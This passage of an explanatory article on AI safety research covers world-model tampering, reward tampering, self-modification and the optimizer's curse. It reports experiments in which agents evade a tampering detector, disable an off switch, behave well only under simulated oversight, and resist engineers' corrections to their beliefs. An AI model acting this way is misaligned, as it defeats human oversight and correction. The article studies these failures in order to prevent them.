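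These examples are not a general proof. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, perhaps with a person's name and photographs, and the description may not match anything in the model. The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

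### Why the world model becomes part of the goal

Everitt and colleagues call Hibbard's proposal a belief-based reward. The world model summarises the history so far in a belief state, a list of numbers it uses to make predictions. The reward function takes this belief state as its input. This guards against faked observations as long as the model detects that they are fake, but what the numbers mean now depends on the world model that produced them.

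Suppose the world is in either state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that it is in state 1. One world model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and both representations are valid.

For the delivery robot, let state 1 mean that the parcel has arrived and state 2 that it is still in the van. Suppose the reward is 10 times the first number in the belief state. The two models then lead to these rewards:

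| What the robot believes | Reward with the original model | Reward with the replacement model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% likely that the parcel has arrived | 9 | 1 |
| 90% likely that the parcel is still in the van | 1 | 9 |

If the robot switches to the replacement model and keeps its reward function, its predictions will be as accurate as before, but it will start trying to leave parcels in the van. Under a belief-based reward, then, changing the world model can reverse the agent's goal without making any prediction worse.

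If a robot with a belief-based reward scored the future with whatever model it would have by then, it could install a model that writes every belief as (1, 0) and expect a reward of 10 for doing nothing. The cleaning robot described by Majha and colleagues has the same opportunity, because it can write a belief that the room is tidy into its own memory. A belief-based reward removes the motive for faking observations, but it creates a motive for model tampering unless the agent also uses current-model evaluation.

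With current-model evaluation, the result again depends on whether the agent foresees its own changes. According to Claim 8 in the paper, an agent that does may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private. The delivery robot predicts that after the switch it would leave the parcel in the van. Under its original model, the resulting belief would be (0.1, 0.9), so the switch scores 1 and keeping the original model scores 9. The robot would refuse the switch even if the replacement model were somewhat more accurate, and it would have the same reason to resist retraining by engineers.

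Claim 9 states that, under the same two assumptions, agents that ignore such changes have no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model. The robot expects to keep planning with its original model, so it expects a score of 9 with or without the switch. Everitt and colleagues also design this agent to assume that its future selves will not use their new models as evidence about the world, since otherwise it might change the model to send information to its future selves. Engineers can retrain the robot without resistance. But Claim 9 does not give the robot a reason to protect its model, so it might accept a damaging change in exchange for a trivial benefit, as the ignorant robot did when the edit freed some memory.

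**If the model is not private.** Suppose that a supervisor reads the robot's belief state and unlocks doors for robots that report low risks. The diagram gains the path

action → world model → supervisor → parcel's position → reward

which doesn't pass through any later decision by the robot. Even a robot that ignores changes to its own planning could now gain by altering the model, and Claim 9 no longer holds.

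If the reward function is not fixed, a robot that foresees its own changes could install the replacement model and rewrite its reward function to use the second number. Its goal would survive even though both parts had changed, so the robot would no longer need to keep its old model to preserve the goal. It would be worse if engineers refitted the reward function to the robot's belief states after every update, because the robot could then influence its next reward function by influencing its model. An agent that maximises its future rewards might exploit this, which is a reason to combine belief-based rewards with current-reward-function optimization, as Everitt and colleagues suggest.

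A reward function can misread a belief state even when the model is private and the reward function is fixed. A real belief state may consist of thousands of numbers inside a neural network, some of which the reward function may interpret wrongly. Suppose that when the robot sits in a dark cupboard, its belief state happens to resemble the ones that follow a successful delivery. The robot would then have a reason to go to the cupboard, even though its world model was unchanged and correctly represented where it was. This is model exploitation, and the error is in how the reward function scores the belief state. Everitt and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that an agent that leaves its model alone keeps a stable relationship between states of the world and belief states, which makes the belief states interpretable at least in principle.

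The belief state must also contain the information the task depends on. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the parcel only if some possible future observation would show where the parcel is. The gridworld meets this condition, because adding a fifth fake clears the agent's view and reveals the real diamonds again.

### Tests in a simulated world

The first experiments on tampering by neural network agents in a 3D world tested reward tampering and did not cover world models. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built *REALab* (2020), a platform that stores an agent's feedback in physical objects inside the simulation. The simplest is a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number, so an agent that pushes one of them changes the feedback it receives.

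In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used the platform to compare training methods. In their main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door and collects a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

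Their own method starts from approval, a score for how good an action is overall, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest approval at each step. But an agent that receives approval for the action it has just taken can still gain from tampering. Suppose useful work has an approval of 1, pressing a button has an approval of 0, and the button adds 100 to the next feedback. The agent will receive feedback of 1 for working and 100 for pressing the button.

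In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and receives approval for the other, called the query. If the agent presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 50 to the approval for every query. Approval then averages 51 for queries about work and 50 for queries about the button, so training still favours work.

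The general argument takes one line. Let δ(k) be the true approval of query k, c the corruption caused by the action taken, and π(k) the probability that the policy selects k. The average training update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

where ∇log π(k) is the direction in which to adjust the network to make k more likely. The corruption splits off into its own term because the agent draws k and its action independently. That term is zero, since the average of ∇log π(k) under the policy is always zero. On average, therefore, the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from uncorrupted approval.

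The table gives the main results, along with those of a control agent that trained on true rewards stored out of its reach.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
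| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Control with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The control agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent suggests how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered no more often than that. Agents with ordinary approval exploited any blocks that lay on their way to the apples but did not seek them out.

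Perhaps the most striking result is that the detector failed against an agent trained with it in place. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on a standard agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode that contained tampering. They then trained a new agent with the detector in place, penalising suspected tampering and ending the episode when the detector was more than 50 per cent confident. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

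The guarantee for decoupled approval depends on the corruption adding the same amount to the approval for every query. Suppose the button adds 100 only to queries about pressing it. If the agent presses it half the time, approval for pressing averages 50 while approval for work stays at 1, so the agent learns to press it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method could tolerate such actions if the agent rarely took them. In this example, work keeps the higher score only if the agent presses the button less than 1 per cent of the time. The experiments used a simulated supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Human approval would be slower to collect and less accurate.

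The results support the general claim that a training method can create or remove an incentive to tamper. They do not test Claims 8 and 9, because none of these agents planned with a learned world model and the blocks stored only their feedback.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later applied approval to plans that take several steps. They tested their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), on language models and on gridworlds that represent sensor tampering. The agent optimises only over a short horizon, and an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. An agent trained this way gains nothing from preparing a trick whose reward would come after its horizon, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

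*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced one of the gridworld tests, in which blocking a camera disables a penalty and lets the agent score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases, and MONA with an ideal overseer reduced this to zero. The overseer matters because the more closely its approval follows the outcomes the agent achieves, the more MONA resembles ordinary reinforcement learning. A short horizon also gives no protection against tampering that brings an immediate benefit, which is why the agents with ordinary approval in REALab tampered with blocks along their path.

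## Where the present model misjudges a change to itself

Current-model evaluation blocks a harmful change only if the present model predicts the harm. The delivery robot in the earlier examples knew exactly what would happen if it set its collapse estimate to 0, and the formal models of self-modification likewise assume that every agent knows exactly what its edits will do. A real agent would have to predict the effects of an edit, much as it predicts the effects of walking across a floor, and it could get them wrong.

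### An edit that looks like a speed-up

Suppose the robot finds an edit that would make its route planning faster. If the edit does nothing else, the robot will deliver by the safe route S slightly sooner and score 7 instead of 6. But the edit might also damage the collapse estimate, and the robot would then take the short route B over the weak floor, which is worth -10. The robot puts the chance of damage at 0.05, so the edit scores

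0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × (-10) = 6.65 - 0.5 = 6.15

This is more than 6, so the robot makes the edit. If the true chance of damage is 0.5, the edit is worth 3.5 - 5 = -1.5.

The robot followed the realistic rule correctly, and its estimate of the floor was right. Its only mistake was about the edit. If the robot believes the chance of damage is q, the edit scores 7 - 17q, so it will approve any such edit when q is below 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

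If the damage occurs, the result is model tampering, but it came about through model exploitation, since the robot's unchanged model misjudged the edit.

The robot could try the edit on a copy of its program first. If a trial always revealed the damage, the plan "try it, then decide" would score 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 6 = 6.95, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 0.8 of its score for the trial. At the true odds, the trial would be worth 8, raising the robot's expected result from -1.5 to 6.5. An agent that is too confident about an edit will therefore also undervalue checking it.

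Some evidence suggests that current systems are poor at predicting the effects of changes to themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed language-model systems that revise their own prompts, code or weights in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They conclude that a model cannot reliably predict how useful a change to its own structure will be later, and that this restricts such systems to shallow changes.

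### Whisky and gold

Some agents don't take changes to themselves into account. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests for this with a small grid in which an agent walks to a gold coin. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 for every step. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5, but this raises its exploration rate, the share of steps on which it moves at random, from 0.2 to 0.9. It then usually takes much longer to reach the coin. The agent can observe that it has drunk the whisky, so it has a chance to adapt.

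They compared two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rainbow DQN uses Q-learning, which values a situation by the best action available, while Rainbow Sarsa values it by the action the agent actually takes. Suppose an agent beside the flask needs 5 more steps if it always moves well, while a drunk agent needs 40 on average. Q-learning values drinking at 5 + 50 - 5 = 50, compared with 45 for walking past. Sarsa values drinking at only 5 + 50 - 40 = 15.

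In the experiment, Rainbow DQN learned to drink the whisky and Rainbow Sarsa learned to avoid it. The test didn't apply to a third agent, A2C, because it doesn't explore by this method. Leike and colleagues note that Rainbow DQN quickly learns to avoid the whisky if it learns from three real steps at a time instead of one, because the calculation then includes the random moves it makes after drinking.

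The drinking agent makes the same mistake as the ignorant agents of Theorem 15, which plan as if they will go on acting well after any change. The test is weaker evidence about world models, because neither version of Rainbow had one and the whisky changed only how the agent acted. The agents could also learn from getting drunk, because they started every episode sober. An agent that damages its own world model might never have that model restored.

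The difference depends on whether the quantity an algorithm learns to estimate includes the whisky's interference. Leike and colleagues attributed it instead to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or about the best possible one (off-policy, like Q-learning). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation is wrong by building a second on-policy version of Sarsa, which values each situation by the action its policy would choose before the whisky interferes. That version drank the whisky too.

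### Small mistakes that grow

An agent may foresee its own changes and still reason imperfectly. Tětek and colleagues showed that self-modification can magnify small errors in an agent's choices, and they also modelled three other imperfections. The table gives an example of each.

| Imperfection | Example | Most the agent can lose | Does the loss grow? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Suboptimal choices | Within 0.01 of the best total at the start | 0.01 at first, 10 from step 67 | Yes, exponentially |
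| Wrong utility function | Off by up to 0.01 at each step | 0.2 | No |
| Wrong beliefs about the environment | Probabilities off by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | No |
| Wrong discount factor | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | about 87 | No |

In the first three rows, the discount factor is 0.9 and the highest possible total is 10. In the last row, the correct factor is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100. The impatient agent's loss is very large from the start and doesn't grow. With a factor of 0.9, seven good steps now are worth more than all later steps combined, so the agent may give up good results at every later step to get those seven.

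Tětek and colleagues construct a nearly worst-case example for suboptimal choices. An agent gets 1 for each good action and 0 for each bad one, and it switches to a new policy at every step. With the numbers in the table, these policies act well for 66 steps and badly forever after, so the agent gets no reward from step 67 on. At the start, the bad actions together reduce discounted value by slightly less than 0.01, which is within the agent's tolerance. The loss, measured from the current step, grows by a ninth with each step until step 67, and heavier discounting would make it grow faster.

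The third row should not reassure us about the robot's speed-up. In this model, the agent chooses its next policy directly, so it always knows which policy it is installing and can be wrong only about how the environment will respond. A robot that misjudges an edit makes a worse choice, by its own standard, than it could have made, so its error seems to belong in the first row. The error is not small either, since the robot loses 7.5 by making it.

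### Trusting a successor that reasons better

The robot may also have to use its present model to judge a replacement that is better. If it could work out everything the better model would predict, it would hardly need the replacement, so it has to decide on more general grounds, such as how the new model was built and how well it has performed so far. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection.

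People also have to judge systems whose actions they can't predict. The LessWrong page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to think it would try to win and do so competently.

This kind of trust is hard to turn into a proof. The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* describes the simplest formal version, in which one agent trusts another if it can prove that the other's conclusions will be true. Suppose the robot acts only on plans it has proved safe, and it is considering a successor that would follow the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, the robot has to prove that any plan the successor proves safe really is safe, which amounts to proving that its own proofs can be trusted.

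Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. This is called the Löbian obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same inconsistency in several standard logics of knowledge and belief once they can express sentences about themselves, and proposes two replacements.

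The robot could approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but in a long chain, each successor might then be weaker than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two earlier constructions that avoid this, in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It also proposes a third solution.

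According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that trusts its successor without any reason can put off a task forever, because it always expects a later version of itself to do it. The known results about trusting successors apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as ones that accept any plan above a threshold. There is still no general account of when an agent that maximises expected value should trust a better successor.

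### Tests instead of proofs

Practical self-improving systems mostly avoid this obstacle by testing changes instead of proving them safe. But tests also have limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied automated gates, programs that accept or reject each proposed update. They proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their counterexample is an update that runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

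A gate can still accept fewer bad changes by rejecting more good ones. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, accepts only updates that come with a proof, and Moser and colleagues show that any such gate will reject infinitely many real improvements. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, nevertheless argues for requiring such proofs, partly because of progress in verification and language models.

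A gate that runs a fixed set of tests under a time limit can avoid both kinds of error, but only as measured by test scores. Moser and colleagues show how true performance can fall while the scores rise. A program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its test score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but makes it fail another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can now solve only five of the tasks at all. The gate accepts every update, even though none was designed to game the tests.

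A longer test would reveal this decline, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit. They also note that their impossibility results don't apply to a gate that consults a person. The person's judgement may still be unreliable.

Good test results may also be a poor guide to what a successor will do next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that coding agents' benchmark scores did not match their potential to improve themselves further. An agent that chooses successors by their current scores could reject the one that would have led to the best later versions.

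### A false belief that the agent would keep

An agent relying on its present model can also reject a change that would make the model more accurate. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a LessWrong essay, describes an extreme case in which an agent's world model contains the information that one of its predictions is false.

The essay describes a hypothetical set of forbidden states, in which the agent is deceiving people, secretly modifying itself or planning against humans. The agent constantly estimates how likely it is to be in such a state. As this estimate rises, its world model becomes more likely to predict an immediate end with a very negative reward. The prediction is false, and extensive training has provided plenty of evidence against it, but the training process is designed not to correct it. The rest of the world model is accurate enough to represent all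 of this.

Now the agent considers an edit that would remove the false prediction. The edit is so subtle that the agent doesn't classify it as forbidden. The agent then evaluates it as follows:

1. It predicts that its corrected version will enter forbidden states, since nothing will discourage it from doing so.
2. It scores those later states with the uncorrected model, which is still the one in use.
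3. That model predicts a terrible end as soon as the forbidden states begin.
4. The edit therefore gets a very low score, and the agent leaves the false prediction in place.

This looks like a safeguard, although the essay says it is not meant as an alignment strategy. It depends on the same foresight that failed with the robot's speed-up. Suppose an ordinary plan scores 6, a forbidden one scores -100, and the edit would raise ordinary plans to 7 by improving the agent's other predictions. If the agent believes that its corrected version will enter a forbidden state with probability q, it scores the edit at 7 - 107q. It will refuse the edit only if it puts q above 1/107, or just under 1 per cent, so an agent that badly underestimated its own future misbehaviour would make the edit.

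The false prediction also has to survive ordinary learning, which changes a world model without the planner's approval. One commenter on the essay doubts that designers could keep improving a world model indefinitely and still leave it stuck with an error. The essay suggests only that such agents may be possible, "if very challenging" to build.

It isn't clear why the designers would need a false belief. A critic that scored forbidden states at -100 would lead to the same choices with an accurate world model, and the agent would have the same reason to protect that critic from edits. The designers would still have to specify which states are forbidden, which is hard, but the safeguard would not depend on keeping the agent ignorant.

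### Safeguard or obstacle to correction

The process that preserves a useful false belief also preserves harmful ones. In the case where builders reinforced the floor without the robot's knowledge, the robot still believes the collapse risk is 0.2, but it is really 0.01, so route B is worth 9. When engineers try to overwrite the estimate, the robot expects to get -10 if they succeed and 6 if they fail. It would therefore give up as much as 16 to keep them out, although the correction would actually gain it 3 per trip. An agent with a belief-based reward may have another reason to resist, since under Claim 8 it may want to preserve its whole predictive model.

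The robot's resistance depends on what it believes about the engineers. Suppose it thinks that, if they have come to enter 0.01, there is a probability r that they are right and the floor is sound. If they are wrong, the risk is still 0.2. Letting them make the change now scores

9r - 10(1 - r) = 19r - 10

which exceeds 6 when r is above 16/19, or about 84 per cent. At that level of trust, the robot's own estimate of the risk would be 0.84 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.2, which is about 0.04. This is the point at which it would switch to route B anyway. In this simple case, a robot that trusts the engineers enough to accept the edit no longer needs it, because it has already learned what they came to tell it. A robot that does need the edit will resist.

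The same conflict appears in experiments by Langlois and Everitt, who tested their algorithms on a smaller version of the whisky grid and on a grid by Leike and colleagues. In the second grid, the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach its goal, and half the time an interruption there stops it until the end of the episode. The agent can prevent this by detouring to press a button that disables its off switch.

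| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Sarsa, using the action its policy would choose | Yes | No |
| Sarsa, using the action that actually occurs | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

Evolution strategies search directly for the policy that earns the most reward. No algorithm behaved well in both grids. Those that took account of interference avoided harming themselves by getting drunk, but they also avoided interruption. The others left the off switch alone but got drunk.

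In a third test, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it do a real task. If the policy exploited a flaw in the simulated reward, the supervisor aborted the real task. Evolution strategies found a policy that avoided the flaw in the simulation and exploited it in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor consistently caught it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent may be preferable even though it gets less reward, because it makes the faulty reward obvious.

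On balance, an agent's protection of its present model looks more like an obstacle than a safeguard. It helps designers only if the model is already right about everything that matters, or wrong only in ways they have chosen. A learned model will also contain errors that nobody chose or knows about, and the agent will protect those equally well. The strongest counterargument is that an agent without this protection might accept a damaging edit for little benefit, as the ignorant robot did to save some memory.

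Designers can sometimes make an agent treat damage differently from correction. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it treated drunken stumbling as part of how the world works, while still ignoring the off switch. The designer has to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should plan around. The method also works only if the interference depends on what the policy would do in the current situation, so it would not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

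## Whether a planner seeks out its own critic's mistakes

An agent that refuses every harmful edit to its world model and critic can still choose harmful plans, as the delivery robot did when it took the untested path by the wall. The robot didn't need to edit its estimate of the risk there, because the estimate was already too low. A planner picks the plan with the highest score, so an error that raises a plan's score is much more likely to affect the choice than one that lowers it.

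Researchers agree on the arithmetic behind this but disagree about whether a capable planner would look for its critic's mistakes or avoid them, and about whether a better design would prevent the problem.

### The highest score is usually an overestimate

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error:

S = V + E

Let V and E vary independently from plan to plan, each following a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a plan picked at random, the error averages zero. For the plan with the top score, it doesn't. V and E have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score, and a plan that scores s has an expected true value of s/2. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. With 1,000 plans, therefore,

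average top score = 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6

average true value of that plan ≈ 4.6 / 2 = 2.3

This is the optimizer's curse. The search was still worthwhile, since a random plan is worth 0 on average and even a search with a perfect critic would find one worth only 3.24. When the critic's errors are normally distributed, a wider search keeps finding better plans, although the critic overrates them by more and more.

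Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but a learned critic may make them more often. Suppose the critic also gives one plan in 1,000 an extra 20 points by mistake. A search that includes such a plan will almost certainly choose it, because ordinary plans rarely score above 6.

| Plans considered | Average top score, normal errors | True value of that plan | True value of the chosen plan if 1 in 1,000 gets an extra 20 |
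|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With these rare errors, the planner does better when it considers 100 plans than when it considers 1,000, because the longer search has a 63 per cent chance of including a misjudged plan. If each misjudged plan is worth -20 but the critic still scores it at about 20, the longer search averages about -12.

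Heavy-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks only as a power of their size, are worse still. An extreme score then almost always belongs to an ordinary plan with an extreme error. As the planner searches more plans, the average true value of the one it picks falls back toward 0, the average for a plan chosen at random.

A planner can correct for the optimizer's curse by shrinking each score according to how unreliable it is. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A familiar plan scores 3 with a typical error of 0.5, so its corrected score is 3 / (1 + 0.5²) = 2.4. An unfamiliar plan scores 4 with a typical error of 2, so its corrected score is 4 / (1 + 2²) = 0.8, and the planner correctly chooses the familiar plan. But if the planner wrongly treats the unfamiliar plan's score as equally reliable, it shrinks that score only to 3.2 and chooses the unfamiliar plan. A wide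 search will find plans whose reliability is overestimated, just as it finds plans whose scores are too high.

### Tree search as an attack on the critic

Adversarial robustness means a system keeps working on inputs chosen to make it fail. In a LessWrong exchange about whether AI alignment requires adversarial robustness, one participant argues that planning puts an agent's critic under attack even when no outsider is trying to fool the critic.

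The participant describes an agent with three neural networks: a world model, a value network (the critic), and an action network that suggests promising actions. The agent combines them with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of action sequences and concentrates on the branches that look good. The agent is searching for whatever the value network scores highly, and some of the highest scores may come from the network's mistakes. A system trained only to predict what a person would do next runs no such search, so on this view its designers need to worry only about hostile inputs from outside.

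The running example is an agent that should make diamonds. Its critic recognises diamonds well in ordinary circumstances, but it also counts as diamonds other objects, called "Liemonds", which are easier to make. The designers would see a plan to make Liemonds as exploiting a flaw in the critic, but the agent would evaluate it as an easy way to make diamonds.

Training can correct the critic only about Liemonds that the agent makes. Suppose type Y is possible during training, but type X becomes possible only after release. The critic learns to value type Y at 0 but still misjudges type X, and a capable planner may find type X quickly in the new environment.

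A second participant replies that the agent would have no particular reason to think of liemonds. Training rewarded thoughts that led to diamonds, such as studying geology, and never rewarded looking for flaws in the critic. Making liemonds presumably requires a different process, so an agent that keeps improving its way of making diamonds would not naturally arrive at them.

This participant compares planning to choosing pictures from an image generator. If someone generates 10,000 faces and keeps the five that a flawed face detector rates highest, those five will almost certainly still be faces. The detector would mistakenly give other images far higher ratings, but the generator hardly ever produces them.

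The first participant accepts the comparison but points out a limit. Choosing the best of N samples applies log₂ N bits of selection, or about 13 bits for 10,000 samples. If it takes n bits of selection to get an adversarial example out of the generator, applying fewer than n bits is safe. Suppose an agent proposes a Liemond plan once in a million tries, so that finding one takes about 20 bits. A planner that considers 1,000 proposals will meet one in about 0.1 per cent of its searches, while one that considers ten million will meet about ten per search.

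The two agree about one extreme design, in which the agent chooses a possible future h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T)

where U(h) is the critic's score and a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. With T = 1, a misjudged future that scores 20 is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as likely as an ordinary one that scores 5. This agent would need an adversarially robust critic. The second participant doubts that competent agents will plan this way, because considering every future wastes computation and invites mistakes. The first thinks that efficient approximations might work well and would inherit the weakness.

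Training may also leave the agent with a habit of trying odd tricks. Suppose the agent finds a flaw in its critic about once every 100 training steps, and training takes 50 steps to correct each flaw. The habit produces high scores for those 50 steps and then stops doing so, but nothing penalises it, because the correction changes only the critic. The first participant thinks this occasional reward could be enough to preserve the habit. The second expects habits that reliably produce diamonds to replace it.

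They also disagree about agents whose critic trains the part that proposes actions. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training will push the proposer toward blue ones, and the agent may well use a bucket of blue paint in a new environment. The second participant's general answer is that the proposer responds to features that training rewarded and does not try to predict the critic's score. That is a good reason to doubt that the proposer would look for a flaw unlike anything in its training, but it is a weaker answer to the blue paint example, because training did reward blueness.

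### Wanting diamonds and wanting high ratings

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that whether an agent looks for flaws in the critic that rates its plans depends largely on what the agent is trying to achieve. In essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he distinguishes an agent that wants diamonds from one that wants high diamond ratings. The agent that wants high ratings would be fully satisfied by a plan that earned an enormous rating and made no diamonds, so it has a reason to look for flaws in its critic. Turner argues that an agent that wants diamonds, and uses ratings to choose between plans, has no such reason.

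He illustrates this with two versions of a schoolboy. The first cares about working hard. The second cares about doing what his mother would rate as working hard, and he chooses plans by consulting a mental model of her. At first both boys study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the second boy's model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher, and he starts to drift toward the gym. When he becomes far more intelligent, he works out that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a trick.

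Turner's argument does not depend on reward tampering, because the rater can be a calculation inside the agent. Turner also does not object to using ratings in training, since rewarding an agent whenever it touches a diamond might produce an agent that wants diamonds. Comparing plans is fine too. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun still wants to have fun. But if his only aim were to find the plan that he would rate as most fun, he would welcome a plan that merely tricked him into a high rating.

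Turner thinks designers should give up on agents that aim for high ratings. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a rater that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the rater is somewhat smarter. The difficulty doesn't seem to depend on how complicated the goal is, since a superintelligent planner could fool even a rater that only judges whether someone has planted flowers or moved a strawberry. Turner takes this as a sign that the design itself is at fault, because it sets one part of the system to fool another part that is built to resist being fooled.

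He also criticises planners that score every possible plan and take the maximum, as AIXI does. Such a planner has to score the plans most likely to fool it, whatever it wants. A more realistic agent can decide how to search as well as what to do. If it wants diamonds and understands the optimizer's curse, it will predict that searching too widely leads to a bad choice and fewer diamonds, so it will search more narrowly.

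This is current-model evaluation applied to a method of planning, and it has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the critic gives an extra 20 points to one plan in 1,000. A planner that knows this will expect 1.6 from considering 100 plans and 1.0 from considering 1,000, so it will stop at 100. But if it thinks such errors affect only one plan in a million, it will expect about 2.3 from the wider search and choose that, though it is really worth only 1.0. To avoid the curse, the planner needs to know roughly how common its critic's errors are, but not where they are.

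### Three replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replies that planning may be too useful to give up. Developers may build it in explicitly, or AI systems may learn it. Refusing to build systems that search for high-scoring plans would help only if planning were ineffective or if people could be persuaded not to use it. Otherwise, researchers need a way to get the benefits of planning safely, and Christiano knows of no good substitute. He thinks the closest thing to a workable approach is a similar planner with a utility function that gives it no incentive to disempower people.

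Turner answers that he opposes only certain ways of motivating and organising planning. Another commenter suspects that an AI which doesn't take the highest-scoring plan would lose to a competitor that does. Turner thinks the competitor would lose, because a planner that considers everything also has to spend effort defending itself against the plans it considers. The optimizer's-curse calculation supports him when errors are heavy-tailed. It supports him less when errors are normal, because a wider search still finds better plans in that case.

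Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argues that an agent that learns the wrong values can fail as badly as one whose rater is fooled. Suppose designers reward an agent for making diamonds but also accidentally reward a plan that makes convincing pictures of diamonds. The agent might learn to want the pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which leads to diamonds during training but later to a universe full of clear quartz. An agent with either set of values will plan exactly as Turner recommends, without fooling itself.

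Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. Two people obsessed with diamonds might prefer different colours, but with superhuman intelligence both would still make diamonds. If an agent wants high ratings, its rater has to judge every plan the agent can find, so one large mistake can be enough to make the agent choose a bad plan. Shah answers that a rater doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit the rater's errors. He is unsure which approach would fail less badly. He sees one advantage in ratings when designers haven't decided what they want, because the rater can favour plans that help them decide.

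Shah also questions how different the two agents are. In Turner's sketch, a diamond-seeking program starts with an empty plan, samples five changes at a time, and accepts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds. Shah points out that this loop searches for plans that the program's diamond critic rates highly. Turner says the difference lies in what the agent proposes. Training that rewards an agent for making diamonds will teach it to propose ways of making diamonds, while training that rewards high ratings might also teach it to study the rater. He admits he has no definition that fully captures the distinction. Shah notes that if Turner is right about the proposals, anyone arguing that the agent is safe has to explain how training would produce the right ones.

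Steven Byrnes, whose essay on desires in model-based agents described the learning demon, thinks the difference is partly one of perspective. If a programmer and an agent both want diamonds but understand diamonds differently, the results can look like exploitation to the programmer and like clever ideas to the agent. This conflict still exists when the programmer is left out of the description. Byrnes also thinks Turner's objections apply mainly to simple raters that never change, and that a better rater could learn over time and mark down plans that seem sketchy. Turner later attributed much of this disagreement to his own unclear writing, and clarified that he objects to an agent that optimises mainly or only for the rating.

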